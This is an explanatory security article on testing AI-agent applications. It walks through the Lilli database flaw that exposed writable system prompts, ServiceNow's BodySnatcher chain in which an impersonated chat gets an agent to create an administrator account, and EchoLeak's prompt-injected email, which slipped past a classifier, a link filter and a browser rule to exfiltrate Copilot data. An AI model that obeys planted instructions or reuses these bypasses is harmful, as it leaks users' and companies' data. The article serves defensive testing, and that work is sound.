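To find endpoints that don't require a login, a tester sends each documented request twice, once with a valid session and once without. A program can test 200 endpoints with 400 requests in minutes, preferably on a test copy of the application because some requests will write data. Someone who knows the application then has to compare the endpoints that respond without a login with those meant to be public, such as the login page. For Lilli, the test would have listed at least 22 endpoints, and one that writes to the database should have stood out.

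A scan without a login can't replace the authenticated one, because it never reaches the functions behind the login, which make up most of an internal platform. The team should first repair any injection flaws that the scan without a login finds on public endpoints, since anyone on the internet can reach them, whereas only employees and people who steal an employee's password can reach flaws behind the login.

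### From the database to the model's behaviour

Up to this point, the attack could have happened to any web application. It is relevant to AI agents because, according to CodeWall, the same database held Lilli's system prompts and the injection allowed writing as well as reading. System prompts are the developer's standing instructions to the model, and Lilli's covered how to answer, how to cite sources and what to refuse. CodeWall counted 95 configurations for 12 types of model.

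An attacker could have used this access in four steps.

1. She sends a request with an altered field name to the open endpoint.
2. The database executes her command and overwrites a system prompt.
3. A consultant opens a chat, and Lilli loads the altered prompt as if McKinsey's developers had written it.
4. The model follows the new instructions in its answers to that consultant and to everyone else who uses the same configuration.

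She would have replaced the developer's instructions, so she would not need to get past them as she would in a prompt injection. She could tell the model to distort financial advice or to drop its restrictions on confidential material. Her change would not involve a code release, so a review of code changes would not reveal it. CodeWall adds that an altered prompt leaves no log trail. Edward Kiledjian, who reviewed the claims in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026), considers this too absolute, because some organisations log database changes and keep versions of their configurations.

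CodeWall says an attacker could have changed the assistant's prompts but does not claim to have done so itself. An owner can check for such a path on a test copy. The tester uses the database flaw to add a harmless instruction, such as ending every answer with an invented word, and then asks an ordinary question from a different account. If the word appears, an attacker could use the flaw to control the assistant. A scanner would have reported only "SQL injection in a search endpoint", and readers would have needed to know where the prompts were stored to see how serious it was.

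Fixing the injection flaw closes this route, but the prompts are still exposed to the next database flaw unless the account that saves search queries lacks permission to change them. D'Angelo, whose company Promptfoo sells tests for AI applications, recommends that teams look for prompts, retrieval settings and access rules stored as ordinary editable database rows.

### McKinsey's reply and the doubts about scope

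McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirms that a researcher reported a vulnerability and that the firm fixed it within hours. McKinsey says its investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that this researcher or any other unauthorized party accessed client data or confidential client information. The statement does not mention employees' chat messages, the system prompts or write access.

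CodeWall's figures are much more dramatic: 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts. A person close to McKinsey told the Financial Times (*McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*) that the files were stored separately and were "never at risk". If so, the database exposed only their names. But CodeWall had written that it found a direct download address for anyone who knew where to look. Neither side has published anything that would settle the disagreement.

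Kiledjian thinks CodeWall probably found a serious vulnerability, but says its post doesn't clearly distinguish between what the agent could have reached, what it opened and what it copied out. The figures may be row counts the agent read from the database's metadata without retrieving the rows. CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof. Kiledjian also questions whether fifteen attempts and two hours are enough to get full access to a production database, because this sort of extraction is usually slow. He allows that detailed error messages could have sped it up.

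There is little independent evidence. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1412* describes the exposure as alleged and lists CodeWall's post as its only report. Price told the Financial Times that he is CodeWall's only employee, and the post ends with an invitation to potential customers. He also told The Stack that McKinsey's team had proofread and amended the post before publication. That would have given McKinsey a chance to object to the numbers, but this claim also rests on his word. The flaw's existence and quick repair are well supported, but the amount of data, the write access and the failed ZAP scan come only from CodeWall, a vendor describing its own product.

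It is also unclear whether the test was authorized. Price regards McKinsey's disclosure policy as authorization, while Kiledjian notes that nobody has confirmed that the policy covered Lilli's production systems.

### When the input passes through a model

CodeWall's agent sent its input directly to a Lilli endpoint, whose code handled it the same way each time. In an AI agent, a model often sits between the input and the dangerous function, which undermines both the test input and the oracle that a scan relies on.

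Suppose the furniture shop gives its support agent a tool that finds orders by product name, and the tool's code pastes the name into a database command. A scanner submits its usual SQL test strings through the ticket form. The agent receives what looks like a garbled complaint and asks the customer what she means, so it never calls the tool and the scan finds nothing. A normal sentence about a product with an unusual name might have triggered the flaw.

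The tester therefore has to write inputs that make sense to both the model and the tool, and has to try many of them, because the model may respond differently each time. If each attempt has a chance *p* of getting the test text through to the tool, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table gives this chance of missing the path.

| Success rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 60 attempts |
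|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 11% | under 0.1% |
| 5% | 95% | 60% | 5% |
| 1% | 99% | 90% | 55% |

After 60 failed attempts, the true success rate could still be almost 5%. At that rate, an attacker who can open tickets all day would eventually get through. The formula also underestimates the risk, because sixty copies of one sentence mostly test the same weakness. The tester should vary the wording, the language and where the text enters, for example through the ticket itself, an attached document or a page the agent looks up.

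Instead of a damaging command, the test text can carry a harmless marker, like the made-up phrase in the two-identity test. If the marker appears only in the agent's reply, the model may have just repeated it, so a good marker shows whether the system executed the text or only copied it. The tester can use a small calculation whose result does not appear in the input, or an instruction to contact a web address that she controls, where she can see whether a request arrives.

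Here too, the log of tool calls is a more reliable way to tell whether an attack worked than the agent's reply. In the furniture shop's case, the tester would look in three places.

- If the marker is missing from the tool-call log, or the model has tidied up its spelling, the test text never reached the tool. This result says nothing about whether the tool is safe.
- If the marker reached the tool unchanged, the database's own log shows whether it arrived as a value or became part of the command.
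- If it became part of the command, the tester checks the data itself to see what changed.

### Fuzzing tools and tool servers

A tester can avoid the model's unpredictability by fuzzing a tool directly, which means sending it large numbers of unusual inputs and watching for failures. Each input then arrives exactly as the fuzzer wrote it, and failures are easier to reproduce. *ToFu* (2026) starts from the premise that nothing authenticates the arguments a model writes for a tool, so the tool has to treat them as untrusted when it runs. It looks for flaws in tools that hostile arguments can trigger.

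Fuzzers traditionally detect bugs by watching for crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks. *ToFu* points out that many tool vulnerabilities cause none of these. For example, a tool that should read only from one folder may return a file from another without crashing or reporting an error. To detect this, the fuzzer needs the rule that the tool broke, in this case the list of folders the tool may read. A tester can also place a marked file outside the permitted folder and check whether the marker appears in the tool's output.

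ZAP has offered a ready-made scan for MCP servers since May 2026. It connects to the server, retrieves a list of its tools, resources and prompts, and sends one representative request to each (ZAP, 2026). ZAP then runs its ordinary scan on these requests, including injection tests on tool arguments. The developers warn that an active scan really calls the tools, so a tool that deletes records or sends emails will do so. They recommend scanning a test deployment if the tools have side effects.

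The first version had no rules specific to MCP, so it did not look for prompt injection in tool descriptions or for tools with dangerous capabilities. The developers said they planned to add such rules. Because it reuses ZAP's existing rules, it may also not test field names unless the tester turns those tests on, so it could miss a flaw like the one in Lilli in the same way. The scan also runs without the agent's model, so it does not test whether hostile text can persuade the agent to misuse a tool that has no flaw of its own.

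Testing a tool directly shows what it does with a dangerous argument, and testing through the conversation shows whether an outsider can get the model to produce that argument. A team that finds a dangerous argument should fix the tool even if the model has so far refused to write it, because a different model may write it.

Some flaws arise only when tools are used together. Suppose the furniture shop's agent has one tool that saves the text of a customer's attachment as a note, and another that builds a database command from the notes. The first tool works correctly if it saves the text unchanged. The second may pass its tests because its developer assumed that only staff write notes and tested it with such notes. A customer could then reach the database through an attachment.

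*ChainFuzzer* (2026) targets flaws of this type, which arise in workflows of several tools. It uses greybox fuzzing, which uses partial information about the program's internals to choose the next inputs. This helps because the number of possible sequences grows quickly with their length. An agent with 10 tools has 90 ordered pairs of different tools and 720 ordered triples, before the fuzzer varies any arguments. If the fuzzer can identify which tool's output may become another tool's input, it can skip the sequences in which nothing passes from one step to the next.

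## ServiceNow's Virtual Agent and a path built from minor weaknesses

At McHire and Lilli, a single flaw was enough to expose the data, so one check could have caught it. BodySnatcher, a flaw in ServiceNow's software, fits the claim about multi-step attacks better, because Aaron Costello of the security firm AppOmni, who found it, thought the first weaknesses on the path carried little risk by themselves. Companies use ServiceNow to run IT support, HR requests and other internal services. Costello showed that an outsider who knew an administrator's email address could get one of ServiceNow's AI agents to create a new administrator account for the outsider.

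AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, ServiceNow fixed it a week later, and the details became public in January 2026. MITRE's official record, *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), rates its severity 9.3 out of 10 and confirms that an attacker could impersonate another user without logging in. The account of the individual steps comes from AppOmni, which sells protection for ServiceNow's agents. *AppOmni Uncovers Agentic AI Security Vulnerability in ServiceNow’s API and Agents* (Willing, 2026) quotes ServiceNow as saying that it knew of no attacks on customers, so the evidence is a researcher's demonstration.

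### How the chatbot identified its users

ServiceNow's chatbot, Virtual Agent, works out what an employee wants and starts a matching workflow, such as one for ordering a laptop. These workflows, called topics, can do only what their developers built into them. Employees can also reach the chatbot from Slack or Microsoft Teams without logging in to ServiceNow. Their messages arrive through the Virtual Agent API, and ServiceNow must identify both the program that sent each message and the employee who wrote it.

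Victor Chen, a ServiceNow employee, explains in a guide updated on 27 October 2025 that ServiceNow authenticates the connecting program, not the user. The program can prove its identity with a fixed secret, which works like a password. It then sends the user's email address, and ServiceNow links the conversation to the account with that address.

This is reasonable if the program has already checked who the user is. ServiceNow's *Account linking in pre-built messaging integrations* describes automatic linking for Slack, Teams and Workplace from Facebook, where each user already has an account with the messaging service. In effect, ServiceNow relies on Slack to have checked the address, and the secret shows that the message came from Slack.

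ServiceNow later added connections that let outside AI agents communicate with its own. These also used a fixed secret and matched users by email address, but ServiceNow shipped the same secret to every customer. Anyone who learned it could pose as the trusted program and then impersonate any employee by supplying that employee's email address.

AppOmni judged the risk of these problems alone "relatively minimal". An attacker could message a human on the support desk in an administrator's name, perhaps asking for a new account, but could not hold a conversation because the replies went to an address he did not control. The risk probably depended on the customer, though. If a company had built a topic that approved purchases without further checks, impersonating its finance director might already have been serious.

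### Two routes to the same agents

ServiceNow has a separate API that lets outside agents use its agents. According to ServiceNow (2025), callers authenticate with an API key or with OAuth, a standard way to give a program limited access to an account. AppOmni also found that this API required a ServiceNow account and that an attacker could not bypass this requirement. A tester who sent the API a request without credentials would have seen it refused and recorded the test as passed.

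Costello read the code behind this API and found that it rewrote each request in the chatbot's format and put it in the chatbot's queue, where an internal topic started the agent. The Virtual Agent API also put messages in that queue. An attacker with the shared secret and an email address, but no account, could therefore write a message in the chatbot's format and send it through the Virtual Agent API.

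Costello also needed to know what such a message had to contain. ServiceNow kept the necessary values in a protected script that customers could not open, but other scripts could use the values. As an administrator, he could run a line of code that printed about 1,000 of them, including the identifier of the internal topic.

Costello also found that an agent could run on a channel where no one had deployed it, as long as the agent was active and the user had the necessary permissions. A company that had never connected an agent to its chatbot could therefore still be at risk. Customers had generally believed that, outside testing, an agent could run only on a channel where someone had deployed it.

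ServiceNow supplied one example agent that could create records in any table, including the tables for user accounts and roles. Its record-creating tool asked for confirmation before each write. The attacker never saw these requests because the agent's replies went elsewhere, but he could guess when they would come, so he waited a few seconds and sent his approval from the same impersonated conversation. After approving the account and then its administrator role, he set a password through the ordinary "forgot password" page.

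None of this required prompt injection. The agent received a plainly worded request from someone who appeared to be an administrator, so a filter for malicious prompts would probably have had little to detect.

### The path as preconditions and effects

To find such a path, a tester can list what an attacker needs to use each weakness (its preconditions) and what the attacker gains from it (its effects). The table lists both for BodySnatcher. The answers about control checks are inferences, because nobody has published results of such checks from before the fix.

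| Weakness | What the attacker needs | What he gains | Likely control check | Would it pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared secret | The secret, identical for every customer | He can send messages to the chatbot as an unknown outsider | Does the API refuse callers without the secret? | Yes, but a check that each customer has a different secret would fail |
| Email linking | Access to the chatbot and an employee's email address | A conversation under that employee's identity | Does ServiceNow match the address to the right account? | Yes, but a check that the sender owns the address would fail |
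| Internal route | A conversation as a user who may run the agent, and the internal identifiers | He can run an AI agent with that user's permissions | Does the agent-to-agent API require a login? | Yes, but the same check on the chatbot's API would fail |
| Record agent | The ability to run this agent as an administrator | A new account with the administrator role | Does the agent ask for confirmation before it writes? | Yes, but a check that the approval comes from a separately verified person would fail |

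In every row, the obvious check passes and a stricter one fails. Isolated checks could therefore have found parts of BodySnatcher, but testers would have needed a reason to choose the stricter version and would have had to treat the result as urgent. If they had rated the first two weaknesses as AppOmni did, they could easily have postponed the repair. However, an agent's ability to write to any table should have been enough to worry a reviewer.

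The search for a path can be automated. Let *H* be the set of things the attacker has. He can use a weakness *w* when

pre(*w*) ⊆ *H*,

meaning that he already has everything it requires. Afterwards, *H* grows to *H* ∪ eff(*w*), which adds what he has gained. The program starts with what an outsider has, applies every usable weakness and repeats this until *H* stops growing. If *H* then includes something harmful, such as an administrator account, there is a path.

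With *n* weaknesses, this method takes at most *n* rounds of *n* checks. For 200 weaknesses, that is at most 40,000 checks, which a computer finishes almost instantly. The method assumes the attacker keeps everything they gain, so it can report a path that fails in practice because a session expires.

Removing weaknesses from the list shows how much each one depends on the others. The following results are for an attacker who knows the secret, the internal identifiers and an administrator's email address.

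| Weaknesses present | How far an outsider gets |
|---|---|
| Shared secret | Messages to the chatbot as an unknown person |
| Shared secret and email linking | Messages in the administrator's name |
| Shared secret, email linking and internal route | Whatever the customer's other active agents can do for the administrator |
| All four | A new administrator account |
| Email linking, internal route and record agent | Nowhere, because the chatbot rejects his messages |

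Email linking worked the same way as before, but it became much more dangerous once an attacker impersonating a user in a conversation could start a powerful agent. A team that rates a weakness as minor should therefore repeat the search for attack paths whenever a new feature can be reached with the access that weakness provides.

The search cannot find a path that depends on a step missing from the list. Without the internal route, the program would have found no attack beyond sending messages in the administrator's name, which was also the limit of AppOmni's first assessment.

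*AgentLens* (2026) describes a tool that looks for such steps in an agent's code and connects them in a graph. In the coding agent Aider, it connected a function that extracts web addresses from an instruction to one that fetches them. Neither function checked whether an address was internal, so an attacker could present the address of a cloud machine's internal settings service as project documentation, and Aider would contact it if the user confirmed. The tool used this path to build a multi-turn conversation that confirmed the vulnerability. The same approach would have been harder for a ServiceNow customer, who could not read all the relevant code.

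### What each method could have found

No one has reported running a testing tool on BodySnatcher before the fix, so every judgement here about what a method would have found is an inference. That includes the judgements in Snyk's *ServiceNow's Virtual Agent Vulnerability Shows Why AI Security Needs Traditional AppSec Foundations* (2026). Snyk sells several of the kinds of testing it recommends, and it wrote its analysis after AppOmni had published its findings.

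Snyk says static analysis, which examines a program's code without running it, would have found the shared secret. ServiceNow could have run this analysis, but customers could not, because they were unable to open the code. AppOmni describes the secret as a value in a configuration record, so a tool that looked only at program code might have missed it. A single customer would also have had trouble seeing that the secret was shared, because that requires comparing two installations.

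Snyk is less clear about DAST. It writes that DAST could detect "a cryptographic issue", but says in its table that DAST and API security testing would detect missing multi-factor authentication and gaps in identity verification. It does not explain what response would reveal these problems to a scanner. According to ServiceNow's documentation, the Virtual Agent API can work asynchronously, immediately returning only a success or failure message and sending the chatbot's reply to a separate address. A scanner that relied on the immediate response would have received an ordinary success message even if its request had impersonated somebody.

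An API test had a better chance of finding the email linking. The tester could have used two test accounts, as in the McHire example, and sent a message from one with the other's email address. Chen's guide describes the address as part of the request, so the tester would have had a reason to try this. To check whether it worked, she could have directed the chatbot's replies to her own test system and asked a question that the chatbot should answer only for the other user.

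To find the internal route, she would have had to vary how she reached the agent as well as which user she acted as. *The Agent in the Middle* (2026) uses a suitable design, comparing ordinary web access, direct calls to an interface built for agents, and access through an agent, all on the same vulnerable backend. Independent oracles determine what happened in each case.

A tester could have tried three ways of asking a ServiceNow agent to create a harmless, marked record: through the agent-to-agent API without a login, through the same API with a login, and through the chatbot's API with the secret and an email address. After each attempt, she would have checked the database for the record. If it appeared after the first or third, a caller without a login had used a function that was supposed to require one.

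She also has to send the requests to the right endpoint. After the fix, a ServiceNow employee who writes as warren_chan published a set-up guide for the December 2025 release. He warns that anyone can read an agent's description card by default, so requesting the card does not test authentication. A tester who requested it with a wrong key could get a successful response and wrongly conclude that the agent itself was open. If she used a valid key, she could think she had tested the login when she had not.

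The comparison works only if the tester knows about both routes. Costello learned what to send by reading code and printing internal values with administrator access. An outsider who tested only the public endpoints would probably not have guessed the identifiers. But because every customer had the same secret and the same supplied agent, an attacker could study one installation as its administrator and then attack another without any privileges on it. MITRE's record correctly lists the attack as requiring no privileges, although finding it required them. A customer who gives penetration testers only an outsider's access is therefore giving them less access than a determined attacker may have.

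This also weakens Snyk's statement that AI red teaming, its term for simulated attacks on AI applications, would reveal the complete takeover. Testers who started inside an impersonated administrator's conversation might well have discovered what the record agent could do, but it is less clear that they would have got into that conversation from outside. An agentic penetration test would have faced the same problem unless the customer gave it administrator access and the available code.

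### Which weakness to repair

Opinions differ on which weakness was the main one. Snyk considers it to be broken function level authorization, where the server does not check whether a caller may use a particular function. An attacker could reach this weakness only after exploiting the secret and the email linking. MITRE's record classifies the flaw only as execution with unnecessary privileges. AppOmni focuses on the insecure settings of the connections and agents. The demonstrated attack needed every step, so fixing any one of these would have stopped it, but the fixes differ in how well they protect against later attacks.

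| Repair | What it stops | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the secret | Attacks with the old secret | Impersonation by anyone who obtains the new one |
| Remove the supplied record agent | Attacks that use this agent | The same attack with another powerful agent |
| Require a second factor for account linking | Impersonation with only the secret and an email address | Attacks that reach a powerful agent in some other way |
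| Check the user's login wherever a request can start an agent | Starting agents through a less protected route | Misuse by people who have logged in |
| Prevent agents from changing accounts, roles and login settings | Using an agent to become an administrator | Harm within the agent's remaining permissions |

ServiceNow responded immediately by replacing the secrets and removing the record agent. AppOmni calls these "point-in-time fixes" because customers may have made the same configuration choices in their own code, or may build equally powerful agents.

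A second factor, such as a code from an authenticator app, would have stopped the impersonation even if the attacker had a stolen secret. The platform already supported this, since ServiceNow's instructions for text-message conversations include a setting that requires a second factor for account linking. AppOmni warns that selecting the setting is not enough, because the script that links the accounts must also check for the second factor. A tester should therefore try to link an account without the code instead of relying on the settings page. When one AI agent contacts another, there may be no one to enter a code, so the calling agent would need some other proof that the user had logged in.

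Stopping the attacker at the end of the path is less reliable. A company could require single sign-on for every login, which would keep the new account from logging in with a password. But AppOmni points out that the attacker could have told the agent to re-enable direct logins or to create a new API endpoint that required no login.

Limits on the agent's permissions also protect against attacks that don't begin with impersonation. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* describes earlier research by AppOmni in which an ordinary user hid instructions in a data field. A more privileged user's agent later read them and had more powerful agents carry them out. The attack succeeded with ServiceNow's prompt injection protection turned on. ServiceNow said the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation. Requiring a second factor for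 account linking would not stop this attack, because the attacker impersonates nobody. In either attack, though, an agent without permission to assign roles could not make the attacker an administrator.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) analyses a similar weakness in Sourcegraph's coding agent Amp, which could edit its own configuration file. An attacker could use this to run arbitrary commands. The paper treats this as a violation of the old security principle that a component must not be able to tamper with the settings that keep it secure. ServiceNow's record agent could likewise change who had administrator rights. A company that needs an agent to create support tickets can give it permission to write to the ticket table and nothing else.

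The confirmation step also needs fixing. An attacker who had taken over the conversation could both make the request and approve it, so asking for confirmation only delayed the attack. For actions such as creating an administrator, approval should come through a separate session where the user has logged in, and the approver should see exactly what the agent is about to write.

These fixes do not protect against attacks through features unrelated to agents. Arghire's *ServiceNow Patches 3 Critical Code Injection Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports three more maximum-severity flaws, two of which let attackers run code. Security NEXT's *「ServiceNow」に複数のクリティカル脆弱性* (2026) describes an image upload function whose faulty access control could let attackers change data without logging in and possibly gain higher privileges.

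After a repair, the owner can test each step of the attack separately, so that a fix to an early step doesn't hide a weakness in a later one. The original attack would fail as soon as ServiceNow rejected the old secret, even if the email linking and the internal route were unchanged. On a test installation, the owner can start the tester at each step with what the previous step would have provided. He first gives her the new secret and checks whether she can still impersonate another user. He then places her in a conversation as a test administrator and checks whether she can start an agent from there. Finally, he lets her run the agent directly and try to assign a role.

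## EchoLeak and the three defences one email passed

The attack on ServiceNow needed no prompt injection, because the attacker could pose as an administrator and make requests directly. In EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the attacker could only send an email. Without an account, a shared secret or direct access to the assistant, he needed indirect prompt injection to start the attack and several more steps to get the data out.

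Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant for users of Microsoft's office software. When an employee asks it a question, it searches her mailbox, files and Teams chats and adds relevant passages to the model's prompt. Researchers at the security firm Aim Security found that a passage from a stranger's email could make Copilot leak the others. They told Microsoft in January 2025 and published their findings in June. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists the vulnerability's severity as 9.3 out of 10.

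The technical details come from Aim, which found the vulnerability and sold protection against such attacks (Ravia, 2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*). Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe the attack step by step in their case study, *EchoLeak*, but they worked from public material and did not reproduce the attack.

### From the inbox to the attacker's server

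Copilot first had to retrieve the email. Aim's researchers wrote a long message covering many common workplace topics, so that a question about any of them might lead Copilot to retrieve it. The message instructed Copilot to take the most sensitive information in its context and put it into a web address on the attacker's server. Copilot could not send emails, so the address had to appear in its answer to the employee.

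Microsoft had three defences along this route. The first was a classifier that checks incoming text for prompt injection before the model reads it. The researchers' email never mentioned AI and read like a request to its human recipient, and the classifier let it through.

The second defence was a filter that removes links to outside websites from Copilot's answers. The formatting language Copilot writes in allows several notations for the same link, and the filter missed some of them. The leak still required the employee to click the link, so the researchers had Copilot produce an image instead, because browsers load images automatically. The filter also missed the notation used for the image.

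The third was a content security policy, which tells the browser which domains a page may load images from. The policy did not allow the attacker's server, but it did allow several Microsoft services, some of which fetch content from any address they receive. One in SharePoint worked only if the victim accepted an invitation, but one in Teams worked without this step. The browser requested the image from the Teams service, which then contacted the attacker's server using the address that contained the data.

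The email also included an instruction to the reader not to mention it, so Copilot's answer did not name it as a source. Aim called the attack "zero-click" because the employee did not have to open the email or click anything. She did have to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email. The attacker could get only what was in Copilot's prompt at that moment, such as the chat history and the documents Copilot had just fetched.

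### What each defence assumed

| Defence | A control check it would pass | What it assumed about the other parts |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Send an email that openly orders Copilot to ignore its instructions | The model would not act on a request addressed to a human |
| Link filter | Have Copilot write an ordinary link to an outside site | The chat page would display links and images only in the notation the filter recognised |
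| Browser rule | Have the page load an image from an unlisted domain | The services on the list would not pass requests on to other servers |

The results of such checks were all inferred for ServiceNow. For EchoLeak, two of the three have some direct evidence, because Ravia reports that Copilot removed ordinary links and that the browser blocked images from an outside domain. Reddy and Gujral inferred the classifier's result.

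Stricter isolated checks could have found two of the gaps. A tester could have tried every notation the chat page accepts, without sending any email, and a reviewer could have checked which allowed domains fetch web addresses on request. The classifier is harder to fix because work emails are full of requests to the reader, and blocking them all would block much of the company's mail.

None of the three defences enforced the rule that an outsider's text must not decide where the company's data goes. The furniture shop had a similar gap. The classifier checked the email before Copilot combined it with any files. The filter and the browser handled a web address but had no information about who had chosen it. Ravia considers this the core of the attack and calls it an "LLM scope violation".

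Microsoft (2025) distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely, from deterministic ones, which can guarantee that a particular attack fails. It prefers deterministic defences where possible. The browser rule was deterministic, and its guarantee held throughout EchoLeak. The browser never contacted an unlisted domain, but the rule did not cover what an allowed service did next.

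### The arithmetic of layered defences

Suppose each of three defences stops 90% of attempts, so each misses a share *m* = 0.1. If they fail independently, the share that passes all three is

*m*₁ × *m*₂ × *m*₃ = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or one attempt in 1,000. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes this product as the claim behind layered security, and complains that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

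Independence here means that an attempt that passes the first defence is no more likely than any other to pass the second. If the same tenth of attempts passes all three, 100 in 1,000 get through, and the second and third defences add nothing. *CivicShield* (2026) multiplies the estimated bypass rates of four layers to get a combined rate of 0.045%, but warns that layers may fail together if they all depend on interpreting meaning.

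Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this on 560 agent actions that a safeguard should block. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of them. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%. A set of fixed rules combined with one of the judges missed 1.3%, close to the product of their separate miss rates. Defences that work in different ways may therefore come close to that product, although Yang did not establish that their errors were independent.

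The three defences EchoLeak passed also worked in different ways, so multiplying their miss rates might have given a fair estimate for a random batch of malicious emails. But Aim's researchers adapted to the defences, which no attacker did in Yang's test. When the browser blocked their image, they kept the parts of the attack that already worked and looked for a service it allowed.

If every figure in the example is correct, an attacker who sends complete attempts blindly needs 1,000 on average. If he can see which defence stopped him and keep the parts that passed, he needs about ten attempts for each defence, or 30 in total. The finished attack may then succeed nearly every time, because a filter that does not recognise a notation will miss it in every email. The 90% describes past attempts and is a poor guide to whether the filter will stop the next email from someone who has studied it.

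The attacker can also choose a route that avoids one of the defences. If the leak depends on the employee clicking a link, the browser's image rule doesn't apply, so only two defences remain and the chance of getting past both in the example is one in 100. Once an email has passed the classifier and steered the model, the attacker can dictate the form of the text that reaches the link filter.

In one public competition, the attack success rate depended heavily on whether submissions or teams were counted. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *LLMail-Inject*, invited participants to attack a simulated email assistant. Participants knew how the defences worked, and after each submission they learned which objectives they had met. In the first phase, about 3,000 of 371,000 submissions (0.8%) succeeded completely, but the success rates for teams were much higher. The table covers the scenario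 in which participants had to make the assistant, running on GPT-4o-mini, leak a figure from another email.

| Defence | Teams that eventually succeeded |
|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60% |
| Marking outside text so that the model can recognise it | 53% |
| Detector that reads the model's internal activity | 44% |
| Language model as judge | 32% |
| All defences together | 17% |

Multiplying the four separate rates gives 4.4%, about a quarter of the actual 17%. Multiplying them assumes that teams that beat one defence are no more likely to beat the others, but skilled teams are probably better at beating all of them. Some of the gap may also come from selection, since teams chose which defences to attack and the most skilled may have been more likely to try the full set.

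Layering defences still helped a great deal. In a second phase with stronger defences, no team beat the full set on GPT-4o-mini. Disguising an attack well enough to pass a detector also often made it too subtle to steer the model. Of the emails that the detectors caught, 19% got the model to call the email tool, compared with 4% of those they missed. A company can expect layers to reduce its risk, but it should estimate the remaining risk from the share of determined attackers who succeed within a given time, rather than by multiplying the layers' block rates.

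### What Microsoft fixed, and similar paths since

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild and that customers did not need to do anything.

Accounts of what Microsoft changed are second-hand. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips the overlooked link notation and embedded images from incoming outside content, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to keep external messages out of some of Copilot's answers. They favour going further and letting Copilot use outside emails only when the employee explicitly asks for them. This would enforce part of the missing rule but make Copilot ignore some useful messages. They ran no experiments, so their table of which measures would stop which steps is theoretical.

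The method was already known when Aim found the flaw. In *Trust No AI*, Rehberger (2024) lists 11 products in which he had found leaks through automatically loaded images, including Bing Chat, ChatGPT, Claude and Google Bard. He also describes an earlier attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, in which a phishing email made the assistant search the inbox and hide what it found in a clickable link. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024, six months before Aim's report. Willison (2025) calls EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks on a dozen earlier products. Ravia calls it the first of its kind on the narrower ground that earlier attacks required the user to direct the assistant to a malicious source or severely limited what could leak.

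In July 2025, Microsoft wrote that when a leak is reported, it protects against the general class, including variants. A year after EchoLeak, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described another path in Microsoft 365 Copilot that ended in much the same way. The attacker sent an employee a link to Copilot's own search page with instructions in the search field. When she clicked it, Copilot searched her mailbox and put what it found into the address of an image. A safeguard turned such images into harmless text, but only after Copilot had finished its answer, and by then the browser had already requested the image. The request went to Bing, which the browser rule allowed, and Bing's image search contacted the attacker's server.

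The list of allowed domains that Ravia published with EchoLeak already included Bing. This suggests that Microsoft dealt with the Teams service without checking every other allowed service for the same behaviour, although Ravia's list and the SearchLeak attack may concern different Copilot pages. Varonis, which sells data security products, writes that each weakness might have seemed manageable alone and that the attack needed all three. Microsoft says in *CVE-2026-42824* that it has fully mitigated the flaw. Varonis had earlier found a one-click leak in the consumer version of Copilot, which Taler (2026) describes in *Reprompt*.

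Other companies' assistants have had similar problems. Willison's *41 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* records a case from late 2025 in which a poisoned web guide made Google's coding tool Antigravity collect credentials and code and send them out. By 2026, the list also included a leak from Claude through a web-fetching tool whose design was meant to prevent such leaks. Checkmarx, a security vendor, reports leaks through image requests in Google Gemini and Copilot Chat. It suspects that most AI agents have similar flaws but gives no count.

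### An end-to-end test with a planted secret

An end-to-end test runs the attack from the attacker's first action to the harm. To test an assistant like Copilot, a company could set up a test employee and place an invented project code in a file that only she can read. The tester emails her from an outside account, with instructions to put the code into a web address on a server the tester controls. Someone then logs in as the employee and asks the assistant ordinary questions. If the code reaches the server, the attack has worked.

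The code serves the same purpose as the made-up phrase in the two-identity test. Placing a different code in each of the mailbox, the file store and the chat history would show which source leaked. The tester should also look for encoded versions of each code, as the model may encode the code to fit it into an address.

The email has to come from outside the organisation, because filters may treat a colleague's message differently. The mailbox also has to contain other messages that the assistant could retrieve instead. Abdelnabi and colleagues found that the assistant running on GPT-4o-mini was hardest to attack when it read only two emails, and that longer contexts led to more successful attacks. The attacker's email came last in the two-email setting, so its position may also have mattered. Either way, testing with an almost empty mailbox could make an assistant look safer than it is.

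The oracle should watch outgoing traffic, ideally at the tester's own server. In EchoLeak, the company's network monitor might have recorded only a request to Microsoft Teams. In SearchLeak, an oracle that read the finished answer would have found harmless text, because the data had already left. The tester also needs to use the real browser or office application, because that application requests the image.

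If no code arrives, the tester needs to know where the attempt stopped. If Copilot never retrieves the email, she learns nothing about the three defences. Abdelnabi and colleagues recorded for each submission whether the assistant retrieved the email, whether a detector caught it, and whether the tool call had the right address and content. A customer may not have access to such records for Copilot, but Microsoft could use them in its own tests. The tester can test the link filter and the browser rule separately from the classifier by logging in as the employee and asking Copilot directly for a link or image that points to her server. She has to repeat the attempts, as with any test that runs through a model.

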